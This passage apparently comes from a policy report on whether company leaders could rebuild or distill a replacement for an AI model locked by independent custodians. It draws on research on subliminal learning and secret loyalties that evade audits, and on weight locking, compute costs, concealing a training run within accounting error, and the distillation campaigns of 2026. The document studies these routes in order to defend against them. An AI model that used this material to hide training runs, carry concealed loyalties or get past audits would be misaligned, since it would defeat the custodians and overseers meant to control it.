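Students can also learn things that nobody meant to teach them. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train a student on the rest. After this training, the student is more likely to say cats when asked for its favorite animal.

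Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights. Changing the teacher's weights to make it prefer cats also slightly changes the numbers it generates. Because the student started from the same weights, training it on those numbers tends to change it in the same direction, so it picks up the preference too. A preference for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect can also transmit misaligned behavior, and is particularly strong when teacher and student share a base model.

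Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. They found it when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the standing instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model.

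Tang and colleagues later found the effect when all the weights were trained, and between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data. Sharing a base model still made a large difference when students learned from numbers the teacher had written. Among small models that clearly acquired the preference, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points if teacher and student were the same model, and by 0.8 points if they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data. When the teacher instead graded the students' own text, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Most of these experiments used models with 160 million weights, and some of the strongest transfer between different models came after training that had damaged the student's general ability.

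A company that distills a replacement from a locked model will often start from a closely related model, such as an earlier checkpoint, and the effect is strongest between related models. If the locked model has a secret loyalty, the student might inherit it even from answers about unrelated subjects, such as accounting or chemistry. Even an honest company could spread a loyalty by using a compromised model to train its successors.

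Auditors might not notice a loyalty or bias passed on by distillation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favor a particular politician under narrow conditions. Audits that relied only on questioning the finished models rarely caught the loyalty. Checks of the training data found the planted examples even when they were about 3% of the total, though with more false alarms. But those examples displayed the loyalty openly, and such checks would have nothing to find in a list of numbers. Ordinary prose can also hide a bias. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that a set of merely concise answers carried biases between different families of models, and that none of the defenses tested could reliably detect them in the data.

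Auditors of a distilled model therefore need to know which model produced its training data, and to audit that model too. Questioning this teacher model isn't enough. Tang and colleagues made teachers whose preferences were about equally strong but were passed on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. An audit may have to go back through several generations of models and their data, which is possible only if the company has kept both.

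None of these studies showed a secret loyalty passing from one model to another through unrelated data. A loyalty that appears only under particular conditions is more complicated than a preference for wolves, and may not transfer as easily. Until someone tests this, custodians have good reason to be suspicious of every model distilled from a suspect one.

### Making a model costly to adapt

Some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves resist further training. They also call this locking, but they intend it for open-weight models.

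*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) exploits a difference between running a model and training it. A model answering questions can discard each layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them, but training has to keep or recompute those results to work out how to adjust the weights. The researchers replaced one component of every layer with a chain of more than 140 thin layers that does nearly the same calculation with about as many weights. Running the altered model adds little overhead, at least on long inputs, but training it requires far more memory.

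One experiment tested whether a model with 600 million weights could be altered to resist training. The alteration lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 40.3% to 36.8%. When trained further on new text, the altered model never matched the original's best result. To get as far as it did, it needed at least 6.4 times as much compute as the original, and 109 times as many chip-hours with unoptimized software.

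The method assumes an attacker who has the weights and knows exactly how the lock works, but has far less compute than it would take to pretrain or distill a comparable model. Sakamoto and colleagues say that no such lock can withstand an attacker with more compute. A frontier company has that much compute, and presumably also has the unaltered weights.

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) also assumes that the threat comes from an outsider. Its method concentrates pretraining in a small subset of the weights and keeps the map of that subset secret, which makes further training unstable for anyone without the map. The company that trained the model has the map. If independent custodians held it instead, company leaders would find it harder to build on a checkpoint that the custodians had failed to lock, but leaders could still train a new model without this protection.

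Developers have also tried to make a model's answers harder to learn from. As the title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* indicates, these defenses may fail once the student model is also trained with reinforcement learning, which a frontier company can easily do.

### From laboratory students to a company's replacement

The experiments probably understate what a frontier company could do. In the experiments on long tasks, the students had at most 32 billion weights, and training adjusted only a small add-on to each one. No published experiment has tested a frontier company using its full resources to copy its own locked model. Such a company could train a much larger student on far more of the teacher's answers, then use reinforcement learning.

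The tests may also overstate the students' abilities. Kopiczko and colleagues trained separate students for AppWorld and SWE-bench, and tested each on the benchmark it was trained for. A leader who wanted help with cyberattacks or military research would need a model that can handle problems nobody had thought to include in its training. Gudibande and colleagues thought that copying a model's full range of abilities from a weak base would take a huge and varied collection of answers, closer in scale to pretraining data. Their base models are now far out of date, but no later experiment described here tests whether a student can match a frontier teacher across that full range.

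The strongest pattern in the results is that students depend on the model they start from. The s1 training run took less than half an hour because it started from a model Alibaba had already trained. Distillation is therefore quick only for leaders who already have good unlocked weights, which makes it a less independent route to a comparable model than the formula for *D* implied. Locking every recent checkpoint would slow distillation as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Leaders would then have to teach an older model, an open-weight model, or a new one trained from scratch.

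## Measurements of what retraining costs in compute, time and people

Leaders without good unlocked weights to build on must train a model from scratch. The time this takes depends on how many operations the training run needs and how fast the company's chips can do them.

### The arithmetic of a training run

The usual rule of thumb gives the compute, *C*:

*C* = 6 × weights × tokens

Dividing by the speed of the chips gives the elapsed time:

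time = *C* / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that training achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so 40% is good for a large run.

Training a model with 2 trillion weights on about 42 trillion tokens of text takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If company leaders had 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100), the chips would together do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 40% utilization and finish in about 145 days. Five times as many chips would finish in 29 days. If better techniques made training three times as efficient, the original 100,000 chips would finish in about 48 days.

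The formula fits at least one well-documented run, Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024. Meta trained the model's 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 H100s at about 40% utilization. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 67 days. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours, which would be 78 days on 16,384 chips. Faults probably explain part of the gap, since Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day stretch, or about one every three hours.

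The formula covers one successful pass through pretraining. It leaves out failed runs, small-scale tests and, above all, post-training. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time writing attempts, which is slower work for the hardware than learning from them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assume a utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. (Their appendix uses an even lower range, 1–10%.)

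If half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, the 100,000 chips would need 72 days for pretraining and 289 days for reinforcement learning, or about a year in all. Leadership could make up some of that time by adding chips at other sites, because a model's attempts at different problems don't depend on one another.

### What recent models took

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the example. Epoch AI puts the cost at $490 million, using a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour. That implies roughly 240 million chip-hours, or 100 days on 100,000 chips, so xAI probably used its chips more efficiently than either calculation above assumes.

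Most developers keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI infers many of its figures from benchmark scores or executives' remarks about cost, and labels some of them speculative. The last column below applies the formula to each estimate, assuming 100,000 chips at 40% utilization.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Days to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | 5 |
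| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Company remarks about cost | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Developer's own figures | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 43 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate | 145 |

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread. The 100,000 chips could retrain such a model in 29 days at most, or 72 if half the compute went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization.

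Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, which would make them exceptions to "most". A leader who wants the best model available would have to repeat one of those training runs.

Money is not much of an obstacle to retraining. At 40% utilization, repeating a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost between $104 million and $208 million at the prices Denain and Wu assume. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and data centers between July and September 2026. The repeat run would therefore cost what the company spends on them in one or two days.

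The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability also keeps falling. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) put the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. But the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The example's 48 days would therefore give leadership a year-old model, and matching the newest one would take five times the original compute.

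### Speed against visibility

Frontier companies have far more than 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. The margins of error are wide, and OpenAI's true figure could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training.

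However leadership arranges it, the example run takes about 14.5 million chip-days. Leadership can use many chips briefly or a few for a long time, and the choice affects how much of the company feels the loss. Here are some options at OpenAI's size, again at 40% utilization:

| Chips diverted | Share of all chips | Share of research chips | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
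| 50,000 | 3% | 6% | 289 days | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 6% | 11% | 145 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 29% | 57% | 29 days | 6 days |

The number of chips needed is a real constraint for a model on the scale of Grok 4. Taking more than half the research chips for a month would stop most other research, and everyone would ask why. It might also be impossible to combine half a million chips, because pretraining needs fast links between chips and a company's chips are spread across many sites. Taking 3% of the chips would attract less attention, but the run would last more than nine months, and by then the company would probably have a better model.

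This constraint nearly disappears for a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Leadership could finish in two months with 3% of the chips, without affecting service to customers. The share of chips needed depends on the company's size. At SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers Epoch AI covers, 50,000 chips would have been 8% of the total.

Researchers might not find a change in their chip allocation strange, either. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. *Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI post from that September, reports that within a week the allocation of reinforcement learning chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which absorbed about 85% of the freed chips. Custodians who restrict work on a locked model can expect its chips to move to other models too, and shifts of that size are apparently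 routine for researchers.

### Why a repeat costs less than the original

A developer spends most of its research compute on finding out what works. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs behind its released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for work such as trial runs, synthetic data generation and models that were never released.

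Leaders who repeat a training run already know which settings worked and which ideas failed at scale, and they still have the synthetic data. They can also read the company's records, while a competitor has to rely on publications, rumors and the behavior of finished models. Denain and Wu argue that even a competitor could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost.

The saving is probably less than tenfold, though. Some of OpenAI's $5 billion paid for basic research and for ideas that would only help later models, so it wasn't part of the cost of the released models. Denain and Wu also looked for signs of the saving among developers behind the frontier, who should be able to skip experiments and put more of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

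A leader who wants a model with different loyalties has to change the post-training, and the company's records are less useful for predicting the results than they would be for an exact repeat.

### The price of starting from an unlocked checkpoint

Company leaders can skip pretraining if they have a base checkpoint, which is the model before post-training. How much this saves depends on how much post-training the model needs, which varies greatly between developers.

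DeepSeek reported that V3, the model underlying R1, took about 2.79 million chip-hours, of which only 5,000 went to post-training. Turning the V3 base model into R1 greatly improved its reasoning and took about 147,000 more chip-hours, or about 5% of V3's total, at a cost of $294,000. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining. An unlocked base checkpoint would have saved leadership about 95% of the chip-hours at DeepSeek but perhaps half of the compute at xAI. The saving in chip time at xAI would have been less than half if reinforcement learning ran at low utilization.

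A company can also build several models from one base model. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI built three reasoning models, o1, o3 and o4-mini, on GPT-4o. If custodians secure the weights of those three but not of the base model, most of the investment is still available to anyone building a replacement.

An open-weight model has usually already been post-trained, so leadership would pay only for the changes it wants. The s1 experiment took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost at most $20. But s1 mainly drew out abilities that its base model already had. If the open-weight model lacks an ability that the locked model gained from months of reinforcement learning, leadership has to pay for that training too. The second route can therefore cost anywhere from $20 or less to hundreds of millions of dollars, and narrowing that range requires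 specifying which abilities the replacement must have.

### How many people a model takes

Developers' published contributor lists give a rough upper limit on the number of people needed to retrain a model. DeepSeek credited about 200 people on its R1 paper, Meta more than 500 on Llama 3 and Google more than 3,000 on Gemini 2.5. These lists include people who invented methods, collected data, wrote safety tests or built tools. The company still has the results of that work, so retraining needs only enough people to use them. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the smallest team that could do it.

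Even the smallest team needs particular people, because part of the training recipe isn't written down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights as spread across code, documents, conversations and staff. Some engineers will remember why a setting has the value it does, and a leader without their cooperation may have to rediscover the reason.

### AI as a substitute for staff

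The best evidence on how far AI is replacing this labor comes from two companies. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

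The estimate is uncertain. It varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be directly relevant to how many people a leader still needs.

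Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' own output by much more. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn come from labor and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, labor must rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

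Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI accounts for less of the speed-up. When researchers become more productive, their company will want to give them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that this brings AI's own share of the speed-up below half. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress would take 3.5 times the labor with no extra compute, but only twice the labor with twice the compute.

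If Cotra is right, a few dozen loyal engineers might now do work that once took hundreds. If much of the speed-up came from extra compute, a leader would still need a large share of the old workforce. Either way, AI shortens the work people do to prepare and repair a run, but a run that needs 29 days of chip time still takes 29 days.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them. According to the summary in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs and failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for serving models.

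The current strengths and weaknesses of AI agents suit a leader who wants to repeat a training run. Somebody has to watch the run day and night, and agents are already fairly good at that. They are bad at writing the software that serves a model, but the company already has that software, and a replacement with the same architecture can use it.

Agents still need people for longer jobs. OpenAI reported in its September post that a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours. METR (2026) judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, but judgment remains a weak point. In one task in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,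 2026), models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Repeating a training run requires less of this kind of judgment than original research, because the company made the big decisions the first time, but it still requires some when a run starts to go wrong for unknown reasons.

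In late 2026, a leader probably still needs a group of skilled engineers, any of whom could refuse or report what they see. But I would not count on the wider workforce noticing.

OpenAI staff increasingly ask agents for help they once got from colleagues. OpenAI's September post reports that traffic has fallen in a main internal technical support channel for researchers, and that one team has stopped holding office hours. Asking colleagues for help is one way employees learn what others are training. The number of people who would hear about an unusual training run may be falling faster than the number needed to carry it out.

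### What a company's accounts would reveal

A repeat run could be too small for outsiders to detect in the company's totals for chips, power or money. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Spread over 145 days, that averages 89 megawatts, less than 5% of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

More detailed records would help. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours, user and model for every job. They argue that strong auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough for their aim of verifying a slowdown in AI research across a whole company, but catching a single run is harder. If the error applied to all of OpenAI's chips in December 2025, it would amount to about 105,000 H100s, enough for the example run.

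Compute figures are also a poor guide to whether the result would be comparable to the locked model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to raise training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, but did not do so for GPT-5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. An auditor therefore could not safely dismiss a run of 10²⁵ FLOP as too small to matter.

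The cheapest replacement would be the company's next model, which it would already have paid for. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes charts in which Anthropic plotted three unreleased internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. At that pace, a leader locked out of one model would need to wait only a month or two for the next.

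## How quickly rivals have matched frontier models without their weights

A frontier company's rivals have always worked without its weights, and usually without its training code and data. If they still match its models within months, leaders who lack only the weights should be able to build a replacement at least as quickly. The time rivals take to catch up is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how long replacement would take, though the comparison is imperfect.

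### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones on a general-ability index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

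| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

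Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Part of the difference is timing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the six to seven months back from October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. GLM-5.3 was already in use by August 21, when Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) praised its coding in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, so its gap at release was at least two months smaller. The rest of the difference may reflect a real weakness in cybersecurity, since most estimates of general ability are lower. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch AI's average for general ability as about four months. Mozilla's own estimate, based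 on METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, is 4.4 months. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so at any moment they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can.

These lags limit how long locking a model's weights can matter. If custodians had locked Fable 5.1 on the day it came out, leadership could have downloaded a model with the same index score 64 days later. They would not have had to divert any chips to training, so overseers would have had no training run to detect.

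However, an open-weight model gives a company leader no head start, because everyone else can download it on the same day. A leader with a million chips could still run far more copies than most people. The lock on the weights therefore keeps a frontier model's abilities from a leader only until open-weight models match them. On these figures, that takes two to seven months, and it takes longest for cyberattacks, one of the abilities that would matter most in a coup.

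### Closed rivals and a late entrant

Frontier companies match one another even faster. Mantell and Stewart reported on October 23 that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index. Raschka dates the release of Fable 5.1 to about September 1, so Google caught up within about 52 days. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Three companies had reached nearly the same level without access to one another's weights.

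Google must have started work on Gemini 4 long before Fable 5.1 came out, so the 52-day lag doesn't show how long the model took to build. Moonshot had likewise been training Kimi models for years. A lag between releases measures the distance between two development programs already under way. It is a fair guide to how soon a company's own successor model might arrive, but it is unreliable for estimating how long a leader would need to start a separate project.

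xAI is a better guide to how long it takes to start from nothing. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023, and in July 2025 it released Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. xAI therefore reached the frontier in two years. The final training run would have taken only about 100 days of that on 100,000 chips. xAI spent much of the remaining time acquiring things that the leaders of an established company already have, such as a data center, a research staff and working training code.

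xAI also started with some knowledge of how its rivals worked, because its founding team included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to *The distillation panic*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed that xAI had been distilling from OpenAI. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about this in court, he began his answer by saying that AI companies generally distill. The article also describes the practice as standard. Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight ones, and the research institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed models.

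Rivals that match a frontier model without its weights have therefore often had access to its outputs. How much those outputs helped matters for custody, because people could still query a model whose weights were locked.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude against its terms of service. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

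| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value, since the s1 experiment needed only 1,000 well-chosen examples. DeepSeek also used Claude's grades as rewards for reinforcement learning, and a lock that releases only text would still allow this.

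Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Leaders distilling a locked model could switch just as quickly, so restricting that model's answers would not stop them if custodians left a newer model open to unlimited questions.

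The accusations grew during the year. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. A frontier company has no need to pass conversations on in this way, because its customers already talk to the model it would want to copy.

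In September the US government added its own accusations in an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and believe it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. They call the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation.

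The advisory alleges that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before three of the listed models (Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) came out. The list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released after mid-2025. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly predate R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek later released under the same names, but most of the listed models still can't explain how the original R1 came within 130 days of the frontier.

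The claim about Moonshot is easier to reconcile with the release dates. NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Raschka dates Fable 5's release to around June 9, 2026, and Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing Kimi K3 on August 21. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the answers, trained on them and released the result in under 11 weeks. That is too little time to train the whole model on Fable 5's answers, so Moonshot presumably added them to a model that was already well advanced. This matches the laboratory finding that distillation is quick for a developer who already has a strong base model.

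The evidence for these campaigns comes mainly from the accusers. Anthropic attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, partly because account data matched particular researchers at DeepSeek and the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that OpenAI and Google had also reported such campaigns by Chinese companies. All three American companies judged that the campaigns breached their terms of service.

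Alibaba did not respond in June when journalists asked about Anthropic's accusations, and did not immediately respond when they asked again in September. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian attributed the claims to American anxiety about losing technological dominance and called distillation a widely used technique. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Chinese government has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

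Tian has a point about the technique. Anthropic itself writes that frontier companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. This is a problem for custodians, because millions of repetitive questions that would be suspicious from a competitor's accounts are ordinary work for a company's own training team.

### Defenses that the company runs itself

American companies have responded mainly by withholding their models' full reasoning and showing users a summary at most. In the experiments described earlier, student models learned about as much from summaries as from full reasoning, but the companies' own tests show a benefit from full reasoning.

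In Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, describes a similar comparison by OpenAI, using two students that started from the same model. After some reinforcement learning, the student trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the one trained on summaries scored 26.2%. Both students could reason at great length in that test. With a much smaller reasoning allowance, the student trained on summaries led by 18.0% to 13.6%.

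Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to reduce what a student model learns, at least in some conditions, but it doesn't come close to preventing distillation, since a student that can solve 71.8% of real software problems is already useful.

The companies report large gains against attempts to extract the reasoning. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, suggests that new methods cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this figure refers to reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show that distillers collected fewer ordinary answers. Blocking distillers also costs money because they are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and gave up what it considered meaningful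 revenue.

OpenAI published its results on November 20 in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, after OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* had described an attempt to extract protected reasoning that began in July. In the company's internal tests, six AI models played the attacker and adapted their approach to the responses they got. 日本時事新聞 gives the average success rates:

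| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Both the model and the defenses changed between the two columns, so the table doesn't show how much the defenses achieved alone. The attackers also had only the information available to an outside user, which is the more important limitation for custody.

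Company leaders face fewer obstacles to distilling their own model than outside users do. Their staff run the filters that detect extraction, decide which accounts to block and can exempt an internal project from both. The company can also read the full reasoning that it hides from customers, so leaders could train a student model on this better material without having to extract it. The terms of service don't restrict the company either, since it can give itself permission.

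Custodians could make some of these defenses bind leadership by building the filters and usage limits into the audited code that runs inside the sealed hardware, so that three of the five keyholders would have to agree to any change. An independent custodian could also receive the logs, which would probably show any large-scale distillation. Neither measure would recover answers and reasoning the company had stored before the lock took effect, so custodians would need to lock those up too.

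### From rivals to leaders

Leaders start with far more than any rival did. Besides the code, data and stored reasoning, they have records of what worked and perhaps earlier checkpoints that the custodians missed. Leaders of a large American company also have access to advanced chips, and Anthropic argues that limited access to these chips holds back both training and distillation in China. If Moonshot could match Fable 5.1 in 64 days from outside the company, Anthropic's leaders should have been able to do it faster.

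That inference is sound for leaders who can work openly, as Moonshot did. Its staff knew what they were building, and the company could recruit and plan around it. A leader who hid the project's purpose by using only a small group would lose some of the advantage of the extra resources, but would lose much less by passing the project off as ordinary work.

Benchmarks may also make rivals look closer than they are. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, even though it had scored well. They think it is a mistake to judge models from different years by a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Raschka's lags for 2024 and 2026 may therefore mean different things in practice. But Cloutier and colleagues regard GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue,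 so the more recent lags are more reliable than R1's.

Unreleased models make the real gap wider than the gap between public releases. Raschka can date only public releases and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic finished Fable 5.1 a month before releasing it, Moonshot was about three months behind rather than two. Custodians might most want to lock a model the public has never seen, like the three internal models whose results Anthropic recently charted. Rivals' track records don't show how long it takes to match a model like that.

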